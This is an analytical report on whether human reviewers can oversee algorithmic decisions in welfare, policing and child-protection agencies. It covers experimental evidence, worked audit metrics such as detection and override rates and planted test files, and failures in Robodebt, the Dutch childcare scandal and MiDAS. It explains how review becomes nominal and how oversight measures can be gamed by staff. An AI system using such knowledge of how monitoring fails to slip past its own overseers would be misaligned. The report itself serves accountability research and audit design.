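Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, but people with AI did better than people without it.

Software advice can make officers more accurate even when their decisions are still less accurate than the software's own. This would happen, for example, if officers alone were right in 80% of cases, software alone in 90%, and officers who see the software's advice in 86%.

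The losses were in tasks that required a decision. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but these made up only a small part of the evidence. The combination of people and AI also tended to gain when people were initially better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the software, but the analysis does not prove it.

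This pattern does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because the meta-analysis compares each combination with a standard that rises as the software improves. If the software in the example improves from 90% to 95% and the combination from 86% to 90%, the loss grows from four points to five even though more claimants get the right decision.

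An average also can't establish what will happen in a particular office, because most of these experiments did not involve officials and many used tasks with no counterpart in a benefits agency. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve wrong recommendations. Participants like these have no records to check and nobody to call, so they can judge a recommendation by little more than how reasonable it sounds.

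### Whether explanations help

Explaining the software's recommendations might help reviewers to trust the right ones more and the wrong ones less. The Dutch police experiment found that explanations had no significant effect on officers' trust, but it could not test whether they helped in this way because its task had no right answer.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with members of the public as they used a predictive policing system that explained its predictions in words, in pictures or in both. The combined explanations made the retired officers trust the system more but did not lead to better decisions. No form of explanation helped either group match their trust to what the system deserved.

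*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that may explain such results. In that analysis, explanations reduced overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a good reason to check. An officer could quickly verify an explanation such as "wages from Miller Ltd, payroll entry of 14 March" by opening the entry. An explanation that a model gave 12% of its weight to changes of address would take longer to assess than the case itself.

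The Allegheny screeners did well without any explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that a list of the factors behind it could have helped by revealing the false zeros, or hurt by persuading screeners that they no longer needed to open the original records.

### Officials who use language models

Most of this research concerns scores and recommendations, and there is much less evidence on officials who check text from a language model. In the meta-analysis, people and AI together did better at creating things than at making decisions, which is somewhat encouraging for drafting letters. But a caseworker who reads a summary of a file is using it to make a decision, so the better result may not apply.

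Spatola, a social psychologist, reports that in his own experiments, people relied on AI more over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was, and the experiments may not resemble casework. Still, if a summary tool is accurate for months, officers may become less able to notice when it is wrong, and a one-off test would miss this problem.

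Screeners in Allegheny County could compare the tool's score with records that had not passed through the tool, which probably protected families. Summaries also put this safeguard at risk.

Before buying a system, an agency could test whether officers make more mistakes when they work from summaries. It could remove one decisive fact from a known number of summaries, give some officers only the summaries and others the full files, and compare how many cases each group decides wrongly. A third group with both would show whether officers still open the file when they have a summary. All three groups should have the time per case that the agency intends to allow in practice.

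### When review helped and when it failed

Access to independent information best explains the favourable results. The screeners had the call and the original records, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a key reason for their findings. Participants in many laboratory tasks had only the software's output and a short description. Information alone is not enough, though. The professionals in the European study could reject the advice and often did, but they had nothing to help them tell the fair system from the unfair one.

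Skill helped screeners in Allegheny County, who had learned to make decisions before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would do as well. Any benefits office will face the same question once the officers who worked without the software retire. The police experiment shows that experience can also mislead, because professionals can be confident in the answer they expect and still be wrong.

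The screeners also had time to inspect the records. None of these studies tested how much time a reviewer needs, so they don't show whether the benefits office should allow six minutes or thirty. Earlier research linking time pressure to automation bias supports the longer period, but extra time doesn't help an officer who has nothing to read besides the system's output.

The evidence on feedback is even weaker. People who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same mistake begin to rely on it less, which helps if the mistake is common but does harm if it is rare. Officers also get distorted feedback at work, because claimants may complain when their benefit is wrongly stopped but will not when they wrongly keep it. An officer who learns only from complaints could become too reluctant to stop payments, and one who never hears about complaints could keep making the same error for years.

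### What a laboratory task cannot show about a welfare office

Researchers can decide which recommendations in an experiment are wrong and how many. In the Dutch police experiment, more than half of the responses concerned a recommendation that officers would not expect. In a benefits office, perhaps one recommendation in ten or one in a hundred is wrong, and officers who have approved 50 good ones in a row may pay less attention to the next. A half-hour experiment will probably overestimate how alert they remain.

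Other differences make reviewers perform worse in the laboratory than they would at work. Participants usually cannot phone the claimant, ask a colleague or wait for a payslip. They also know that no child or tenant will suffer if they are wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that call screeners might treat an invented call differently from a real allegation of abuse.

But real work also brings pressures that experiments leave out. A participant who rejects a recommendation does not have to justify the decision to a manager or risk missing a target for finished cases. An agency therefore cannot assume that its own officers would do better, or worse, than participants in an experiment. Field studies include these pressures, but it is harder to tell which conditions affect reviewers' decisions. Allegheny County's screeners worked with their own records, supervisors and local rules, and nobody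 varied these one at a time, so the researchers could only suggest which of them mattered.

### Whether Green is right that people cannot oversee algorithms

Green writes that "the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform" the oversight that policies require. Part of his abstract makes the stronger claim that people are unable to perform it. The Allegheny studies contradict that stronger claim, because trained officials in a real office made decisions that matched the correct scores more closely than the wrong scores they saw. The officials also reduced a racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced.

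The evidence supports the weaker version much better. The same screeners still sent investigators to 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked for a mandatory visit. Reviewers in the European experiment did not stop discrimination, and the average result across a hundred experiments gives little reason to expect a person to improve on good software. The Dane County trial raises problems for both sides. The judge did better than the algorithm, which supports keeping a human decision-maker, but the algorithm did not help the judge, so it is unclear why the court needed it.

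It is therefore too strong to say that reviewers cannot correct an algorithm's errors, but it would be just as wrong to assume that they can. Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before using it needs only the weaker claim that this ability can't be assumed. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned oversight works. Green does not want agencies to let software decide alone or to give up algorithms altogether. Walter similarly concludes that organisations should rely on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

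This demand is hard to meet because the best evidence came from a fault in a tool that was already in use. An agency cannot wait for such a fault, but it can test its own officers on old cases whose correct outcome it has since established, and include some wrong recommendations. If the officers correct most of the errors under normal working conditions, the agency has a reason to rely on them. It could not rely on the Allegheny results for officers who see two wage figures and have six minutes.

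## Measuring review in a running system

Once officers are reviewing real cases, an auditor can examine what they did. The benefits office may log when each officer opened a file, which documents they looked at, whom they called, what reasons they wrote and what they decided. No single entry proves that an officer thought about a case, but several together can be strong evidence of whether the review was only nominal.

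Suppose an officer approved 40 stops between 9:00 and 9:20, or one every 30 seconds, and opened the payroll entry for only two of them. This pattern suggests nominal review, though the officer may also have read the files the day before and entered the decisions in one batch. The auditor should check the previous day's log and ask the officer before drawing a conclusion.

The auditor could also read 50 approvals and 50 overrides chosen at random. For each file, the auditor would check whether the officer opened any evidence that the software had not used, and whether the officer could have cancelled the stop without asking a manager. The auditor would also check whether the written reason mentions a fact from that file or would fit any claimant. The EDPS also wants outside auditors to check how uncritically staff rely on outputs, whether frequent alerts tire them, and whether the organisation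 encourages them to challenge the system.

### Two teams with the same override rate

These checks can show that officers do some work on a case, but not that the work improves decisions. Suppose that in one month the software recommends stopping 10,000 payments, and 600 of those recommendations are wrong. Two teams review the same cases, and each overrides 300 recommendations:

| | No review | Team A | Team B |
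|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stops prevented | 0 | 180 | 285 |
| People wrongly cut off | 600 | 420 | 315 |
| Payments wrongly continued | 0 | 120 | 15 |
| Total errors | 600 | 540 | 330 |

Both teams have an override rate of 3%, but Team A reduces errors by 10% and Team B by 45%. A team that chose its 300 overrides at random would on average cancel 18 wrong stops and 282 right ones. That would leave 864 errors, more than with no review.

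The total gives equal weight to wrongly stopping a benefit and wrongly continuing one. Team A spared 180 of the 600 people (30%) who would have wrongly lost their benefit, so the 10% figure understates how much it helped claimants. If the office decides that a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, Team A reduces the harm by 26% and Team B by 47%. Team B does better under either weighting, but the choice of weighting could change the ranking of two more evenly matched teams, so the office should make it before seeing the results.

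An auditor can calculate the main measures as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs changed ÷ outputs reviewed | Both teams: 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% |
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs corrected ÷ all wrong outputs | Team A: 180 ÷ 600 = 30%; Team B: 285 ÷ 600 = 47.5% |
| Wrongful override rate | Right outputs changed ÷ all outputs changed | Team A: 120 ÷ 300 = 40%; Team B: 15 ÷ 300 = 5% |
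| Reduction in errors | (Errors before review − errors after) ÷ errors before | Team A: 60 ÷ 600 = 10%; Team B: 270 ÷ 600 = 45% |
| Time per case | Median minutes from opening the file to deciding | Half of the cases take less than this |
| Variation between reviewers | Files that two officers decide differently ÷ files that both decide | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% |
| Reversal rate | Decisions reversed on appeal ÷ appeals decided | 63 ÷ 200 = 31.5% |

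The wrongful override rate needs a stated denominator. Team A's 120 wrongful overrides are 40% of its overrides but only 1.3% of the 9,400 right recommendations, so an office has an incentive to report the second figure.

The average time per case can mislead. An officer who spends one minute on each of nine files and 51 minutes on a tenth averages six minutes per case, but has barely looked at nine people's cases. The median is one minute. It also helps to report the share of cases that took less time than an officer needs to open the main documents.

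Differences between officers' override rates can show that outcomes depend on who reviews the file, but some differences are due to chance. At thirty minutes per case, each officer handles about 240 files a month, so a 3% override rate means about seven overrides. If the office assigns files at random, chance alone will put most officers between 2 and 12. An officer would have none in fewer than one month in a thousand. The office can test consistency more directly by giving two officers the same 100 files without telling them. If they decide 12 differently, at least one officer is wrong in each of those 12, unless the law allowed either decision. Both may also be wrong in some of the other 88.

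### What a low override rate can and cannot show

A low override rate alone doesn't show whether the system is accurate or the reviewers are idle. If only 10 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the officers override exactly those 10, their override rate is 0.1% and their review is perfect. If 600 are wrong, the same override rate means they corrected at most 10 errors, or 1.7%.

It does set an upper limit, however, if the auditor has an estimate of how often the software is wrong:

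Highest possible detection rate = override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong

For the two teams this is 3% ÷ 6% = 50%. Even if every override had been right, 300 people would still have wrongly lost their benefit. An office's claim that its officers catch most errors must be false if 6% of recommendations are wrong and the officers override only 3% of recommendations.

The auditor also has to know which outputs reach the officers. An office that refers only uncertain cases to them may have a high override rate among those cases and know nothing about the rest. The choice of cases can depend on technical settings that nobody outside the IT department has seen. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister by policy topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but flagging every output with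 a score below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs to a human, depending on the configuration.

In an office with 10,000 cases, that would be the difference between 90 reviews and 4,100. The range is partly due to Yorke extracting the scores in some configurations from a point in the text before the model's final answer, a mistake an agency could also make. No officials reviewed anything in the study. Yorke also examined 37 British and European policy documents and found that they do not consistently expect organisations to report how outputs reach reviewers, so an auditor may have to ask.

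### Finding the errors that officers missed

The example is invented, so the number of wrong recommendations is known. A real office knows about the errors its officers corrected but has to estimate how many they missed.

One way to estimate the detection rate is to investigate a random sample of approved stops thoroughly, with calls to claimants and employers. Suppose an auditor investigates 400 of the 9,700 stops that Team A approved and finds that 17, or 4.25%, were wrong. At that rate, about 412 of the 9,700 were wrong. The auditor also checks all 300 of the team's overrides and finds that 180 were right. The estimated detection rate is then 180 ÷ (180 + 412), or about 30%.

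This estimate is imprecise because the sample of 400 contained only 17 errors. The true number of wrongful stops could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 650, so the detection rate could be from about 22% to 41%. The method's advantage is that it uses real errors, in the proportions in which they occur.

#### Testing with known wrong files

The other way to measure how many errors officers catch is to add files with known errors to their normal work. The office can use the same planted files that keep officers alert in training, as long as the officers don't know which files are planted. If the office adds 60 wrong recommendations during the month and the officers catch 18, the detection rate in the test is 18 ÷ 60 = 30%.

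With only 60 files, luck has a large effect. A common way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of files and *z* is 1.96, the Wilson formula gives the two ends of the range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 out of 60, the range is about 20% to 43%. The office can conclude that its officers probably miss more than half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch a fifth or two fifths. If they caught 72 out of 240, the range would narrow to about 25% to 36%. The formula assumes that the results are independent. If one careless officer handled 20 of the 60 files, the true uncertainty would be greater.

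The files have to contain errors like those the software makes. If all 60 involve two people with the same name, the result doesn't show whether officers notice late holiday pay. Errors found in the random sample are better material than errors the office already knows about, which are probably easier to spot because somebody noticed them. The office should use copies with invented names, so that no real person loses money if an officer approves the stop. It should also arrange for somebody to answer if an officer calls the "employer".

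The test also needs to include correct recommendations. A team that rejected every recommendation would catch all 60 errors, and the problem would show up only in the files with correct recommendations.

Using other software to decide which files are wrong would be much cheaper than investigating them, but different programs can make the same errors. For 191 of the 1,199 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same topic and the human coders gave a different one. An office that treated agreement between models as proof would have marked those 191 answers as right. Discarding the disputed questions doesn't solve this, since it raised the measured accuracy of Yorke's main configuration from 69.6% to 79.0% without improving any answers. The human coders could also be wrong, and a benefits office should take the correct answers from payslips and employers wherever possible.

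An auditor should also work from the saved copy of a language model's output, not from a new run, because the output can change between runs. When Yorke ran one configuration five times without changing anything, 5.42% of the questions received a different topic at least once.

### What appeals leave out

Auditors can collect appeal results for free, and an independent body has decided each case, so offices often cite the results as evidence that their decisions are sound. Team A wrongly stopped benefits for 420 people. Suppose one in five of them appeal and three quarters of those who appeal win, which makes 84 appeals and 63 reversals. Suppose another 116 people whose benefits were rightly stopped also appeal, and all lose.

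Of the office's 9,700 stops, 4.3% were wrong. The office can now report that appeal bodies reversed only 0.6% of all stops, while a critic can report that almost a third of appeals succeed. Both figures are correct, but neither is close to the error rate. The reversal rate is too low because most of the people affected never appealed, and the success rate is too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

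Appeals, like complaints, leave out the 120 payments that Team A wrongly continued. They include wrongful stops only when the claimant understood the letter, met the deadline and could face the procedure.

Appeals are still useful for finding out why decisions go wrong. If 40 of the 63 reversals involve holiday pay, the office has found a fault it can fix for everyone, including people who did not appeal. An increase in reversals can also be a good sign if the office has just made its letters clearer. The auditor should therefore look at how many people appealed, who they were and what they appealed about, as well as how many won.

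### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Clerks rarely changed the category, or profile, that Poland's employment algorithm gave a jobseeker. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the decision to scrap the scheme, reports that they did so in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics. A later count was higher, but still below 4%.

If one profile in ten was wrong, clerks who changed 1% of all profiles corrected at most 10% of the errors, and clerks who changed 4% corrected at most 40%. Nobody can calculate the actual detection rate, because there is no independent record of the right profile for each person. The ministry had set the scoring to put fixed shares of unemployed people in each profile, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, and had not measured what help people needed.

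Other evidence suggests that the clerks' agreement did not mean approval. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. That dissatisfaction is hard to reconcile with an override rate below 1% if staff felt free to disagree, although a job centre could dislike the system and still think most individual profiles were right. AlgorithmWatch, like the EDPS, blames the low rate on a lack of time and fear of the consequences. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software also recorded each override and required the clerk to type a justification.

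The override rate may also have missed some of what clerks did when they entered people's answers to a questionnaire, which the software then scored. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that more than 59 points put someone in the third profile, for people the system classed as hardest to employ. Answering that it was the job centre's task to find them work added 7 points, while answering that they could find work with its support added none.

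Suppose a client's answers came to 62 points. The clerk could record the second answer instead of the first, which would reduce the total to 55 and move the client into the second profile. The software would count this as agreement. Some clerks did choose answers to steer the result. An auditor could check whether clerks changed answers before submitting them and whether unusually many totals fell just below the threshold.

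A person given the wrong profile could lose a lot. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the third profile shut roughly 300,000 to 400,000 people a year out of most job programmes. It also gave them free health insurance without requiring them to look for work, so some may have welcomed it, and people who benefit from an error are unlikely to report it.

Those who did object could not appeal against the profile itself. In *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016), the country's human rights ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to find the law unconstitutional, partly because it gave people no adequate way to contest a profile. Some people complained through the general administrative courts instead. An auditor who found no appeals against profiles would have learned only that there was no procedure for them.

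The national figure also doesn't show differences between job centres. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively made the final decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of oversight in the same employment service, finds that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology all influenced what frontline staff could do. An auditor would therefore want each office's override rate, its caseload and any instructions from its managers.

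#### VioGén and RisCanvi

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. As in Durham, officers could have agreed either because the ratings were good or because they deferred to the system.

The Spanish officers' override rate of 5% is higher than Poland's, but it doesn't show that they reviewed more carefully. If 80 of 1,000 assessments understate the danger and officers change 50 ratings, they could correct 62.5% of the dangerous errors by raising 50 of those 80 ratings. If 40 of their changes lower a rating instead, they correct 12.5% at most. An auditor of a system like this should count upward and downward changes separately, because a rating that is too low can leave someone without protection from an attacker.

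Checking whether a rating was wrong is also harder than checking a wage figure. If police protect a woman because her rating is high and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and face the same difficulty the researchers had with jailed defendants in Dane County. How often staff agree with RisCanvi therefore does not measure how often they are right, and their judgments can be checked against later crimes only for people who were released.

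Independent specialists could reassess a random sample of these files without seeing the software's rating or the officer's decision. The specialists can be wrong too, but their judgements would show whether officers agree with the software in cases where an independent expert would not.

### When a measure becomes a target

Managers may want to set targets for these measures, which would give officers a reason to improve the numbers in whatever way is easiest. The EDPS reports that in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

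A minimum override rate would be no better than a maximum. Officers who had to override 3% of recommendations could meet the target on the last day of the month by rejecting whichever files were open, much like the random team that left 864 errors. Officers judged only on their detection rate have a reason to reject anything doubtful, and those judged only on avoiding wrongful overrides have a reason to reject only the most obvious errors. An office that uses either measure should therefore use both.

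Officers can meet a minimum time per case by leaving a file open without reading it. If managers penalise variation, officers may ask each other what they usually do and adopt the same habit, whether or not it is right. The office can reduce its reversal rate by making appeals harder, or by conceding cases just before a hearing so that they never count as reversals. An auditor should therefore count settled and withdrawn appeals alongside those decided.

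Tests that use files known to be wrong are harder to manipulate, but officers will soon learn to recognise the files if the office reuses them or always adds them in the first week of the month. The people who choose the files should not work for the manager whose results depend on the test. The office could also report the detection rate only for whole teams, because 60 files divided among 42 officers are too few to judge any one officer. Team reporting would also give officers less reason to warn each other about a test.

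## Cases in which human review failed the people affected

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan relied on software that led them to wrongly accuse large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud. Officials took part in all three systems. Some Australian officials raised debts by hand and others heard objections, Dutch officials checked families that software had picked out, and staff handled some of Michigan's accusations. Courts and inquiries later examined many of the errors, whereas a working office can usually only estimate how many it makes.

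### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits through its welfare agency, Centrelink. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with pay records from the tax office. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

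The tax office's records showed how much an employer had paid someone over a period, often a whole financial year. But the law based benefits on what the person had earned in each fortnight. If nobody supplied better figures, the software divided the employer's total equally between the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a man earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job, and claimed benefit for the second half. He truthfully reported that he had no income while on benefit. The software would spread his earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, Centrelink would appear to have overpaid him by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefit. He would get a bill for A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty, although he owed nothing.

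#### How recipients took over the officials' work

Centrelink had compared its files with tax data for years before Robodebt, and officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most suspicious. They read the file, contacted the person and, if the two records still differed, required the employer to supply details. They used income averages only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average was accurate.

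For Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years. At thirty minutes each, these would have taken about 300 officers a year, and obtaining old payslips from employers would have taken far longer. The predicted savings depended on avoiding most of this work, so the department moved the process online and asked recipients to explain discrepancies in their income records themselves.

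Many people could not prove what they had earned. Some had to account for income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. The department left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online.

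If someone did not reply, the software used the average. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had a debt based on averaging.

Replying could also lead to a false debt. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the employer's total, without any warning that the software would then spread it over the whole period. In effect, recipients had taken over the officers' job of checking the software, but they had fewer records and did not know how it worked.

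#### What the remaining staff could see and do

Officials handled Robodebt cases before the system was fully automated. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, lists this phase as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG refers to the payroll tax data). When a person did not respond, officials still used the tax figures to raise a debt, so they applied much the same faulty rule as the later software.

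At least one official, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor, raised concerns about robodebt. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, because she feared that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that email.

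Taylor had the skill to recognise the error and the evidence to prove it, but she could not stop it. She might well have scored a high detection rate in a test with planted files, so an agency that measures only whether its reviewers recognise errors would overlook this problem.

Luke Baker, who reviewed Centrelink decisions until 2017, told the Royal Commission that debts used to reach him with an explanation from the debt team. Robodebt debts came without one, and he said staff were not trained to review them. Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that managers told staff who raised concerns that the system was working as intended. Another worker, who testified as "Ms Smith", said the department formally cautioned her for passing on concerns and stopped her serving customers with debt problems.

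These accounts come from individual witnesses and do not show how common such treatment was. They suggest that the performance targets the EDPS blames for careless processing were only part of the problem, since some staff who looked carefully still could not prevent a wrong debt.

Even a correct instruction from an official might have no effect. barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces an Australian Senate committee's 2022 report, in which a welfare rights service describes a client with a brain injury. Centrelink should have stopped collecting her debt while a tribunal reviewed it, and her record contained a note to that effect, but she kept getting calls demanding money. Staff eventually explained that a computer was starting the calls and that they could not override it. They could only offer to reduce the amount she had to repay.

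#### How the scheme came to light

In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By December, newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, which made errors hard to prove.

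The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that in 2015 Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled other officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either person to prosecutors, because important admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

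The Ombudsman's investigation shows that an outside reviewer, like a caseworker with two wage figures, can depend on the agency for the evidence needed to disagree with it.

Tribunals had more success in individual cases, repeatedly rejecting averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court then ordered, with the government's consent, that averages alone could not establish a debt. The Royal Commission later recommended that Services Australia set up a way to identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal problems and bring them to senior officials.

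#### What Australia has repaired

Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Senate committee had evidence linking at least two suicides to the scheme, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt claims.

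The government cancelled debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. After the Royal Commission exposed documents they had not seen, claimants negotiated a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million more in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

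*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered, which makes the average payment roughly A$3,800 before the litigation funder takes A$35 million. People from whom the government collected an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them, and anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The administrators expect to finish those assessments by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

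The rules for future systems have changed less clearly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions and a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review and published business rules. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but agreeing to consider a law does not commit it to passing one.

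Neither recommendation says that an official must check a debt before the agency sends a bill. A separate one on debt recovery comes closer, since it would have staff consider each person's circumstances before they start collecting. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun still summarizes the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The manual phase gives reason to doubt that human review would have been enough, because an official who had to treat a missing reply as proof of income would have produced many of the same false debts, though more slowly.

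### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. It used software to score applications for risk, and officials checked the ones that scored high. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* describes the software as a self-learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged low-income and ethnic minority families. The authority wrongly investigated families and made them repay money they did not owe. Thousands of people fell into poverty, relationships broke down, and some people took their own lives.

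According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who checked a flagged application was not told why the software had given it a high score. An official in that position knows that something may be wrong but not where to look, so a missing signature on a childcare contract, which would mean little in an ordinary file, can seem to explain the score.

Amnesty also found that the software treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. An official who knew this could have objected that lacking citizenship is not evidence of fraud. Without that information, officials could read the whole file carefully and still not discover that the authority had selected the family partly because of its nationality.

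Knowing the reason would not have solved everything, because the authority also punished small mistakes severely. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents who could not account for part of their own contribution to the cost might have to repay the entire benefit. A mother who had received €9,000 and could not document €200 of her contribution could owe the full €9,000. The administrative courts upheld this approach for years, so even if an official understood that she had made an honest mistake, the rule and the court rulings supported demanding full repayment.

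Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent the tax authority had wronged. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

Computer Weekly points out that the algorithm did this harm without using data that the GDPR classes as especially sensitive, such as ethnicity or health. Nationality is not in that class, although it can stand in for ethnicity. The UK's new Article 22B restricts automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, so the stricter rule might not apply to a British system with the same faults as the Dutch one.

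### Michigan's MiDAS

Of these cases, only Michigan's MiDAS system has separate error rates for accusations that staff reviewed and accusations that the software made alone. In the audit that Crootof and colleagues cite, 44% of the reviewed accusations were wrong, compared with 93% of the software-only ones. If the reviewed accusations had also been 93% wrong before review, and staff withdrew only wrong ones, they would have had to withdraw about 94% of the wrong accusations to account for the whole difference.

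Suppose MiDAS flagged 1,000 people and was wrong about 930 of them. If staff reviewed all 1,000 cases and dropped only wrong accusations, they would have to drop 875 of the 930, or 94%, to reduce the share of remaining accusations that were wrong to 44%. That would leave 125 accusations, 55 of them wrong.

The cases that reached staff probably differed from the rest, since it would be remarkable for reviewers to be that good. An auditor would need to know how many accusations staff dropped before they became findings, which the two error rates do not include.

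The source of the evidence may also have limited what staff could do. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that MiDAS spread people's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual pay over fortnights. They also said it sent questions to online accounts that people had stopped using and treated a failure to reply as fraud. If so, an official who opened one of these files would have found an apparent discrepancy and no reply, and could easily have concluded that the person had something to hide.

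In *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger says that the system accused tens of thousands of people, that the state eventually paid $20 million, and that the errors came to light through litigation years after the damage. Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, but given the 44% error rate, putting staff back into the process did not guarantee that later accusations would be right.

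### Two programmes whose results are still open

#### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should examine. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people with low incomes or no work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that a member of staff decides what happens to a claim after the review. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to prevent people from gaming them.

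So the official can correct a wrong suspicion, but only after the claimant has gone through the review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says 21% of the department's existing reviews find a payment error, a figure that does not measure the new model. If a better model raised the rate to 30%, 70 out of every 100 people reviewed would still go through an intrusive check that found nothing wrong. The department says these reviews have saved £1.7 billion, so the question is whether the savings justify that burden and who carries it.

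Selection for review can be unfair even if officials make no mistakes. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each group are wrong. A model selects 1,000 people from the first group and 200 from the second for officials to review. If it chooses no better than chance within each group, officials will find about 50 errors in the first and 10 in the second. Every decision may be right, but people in the first group are five times as likely to be reviewed. A manager who counts only the errors may think the first group is more dishonest, and a model trained on those counts could score that group as higher risk.

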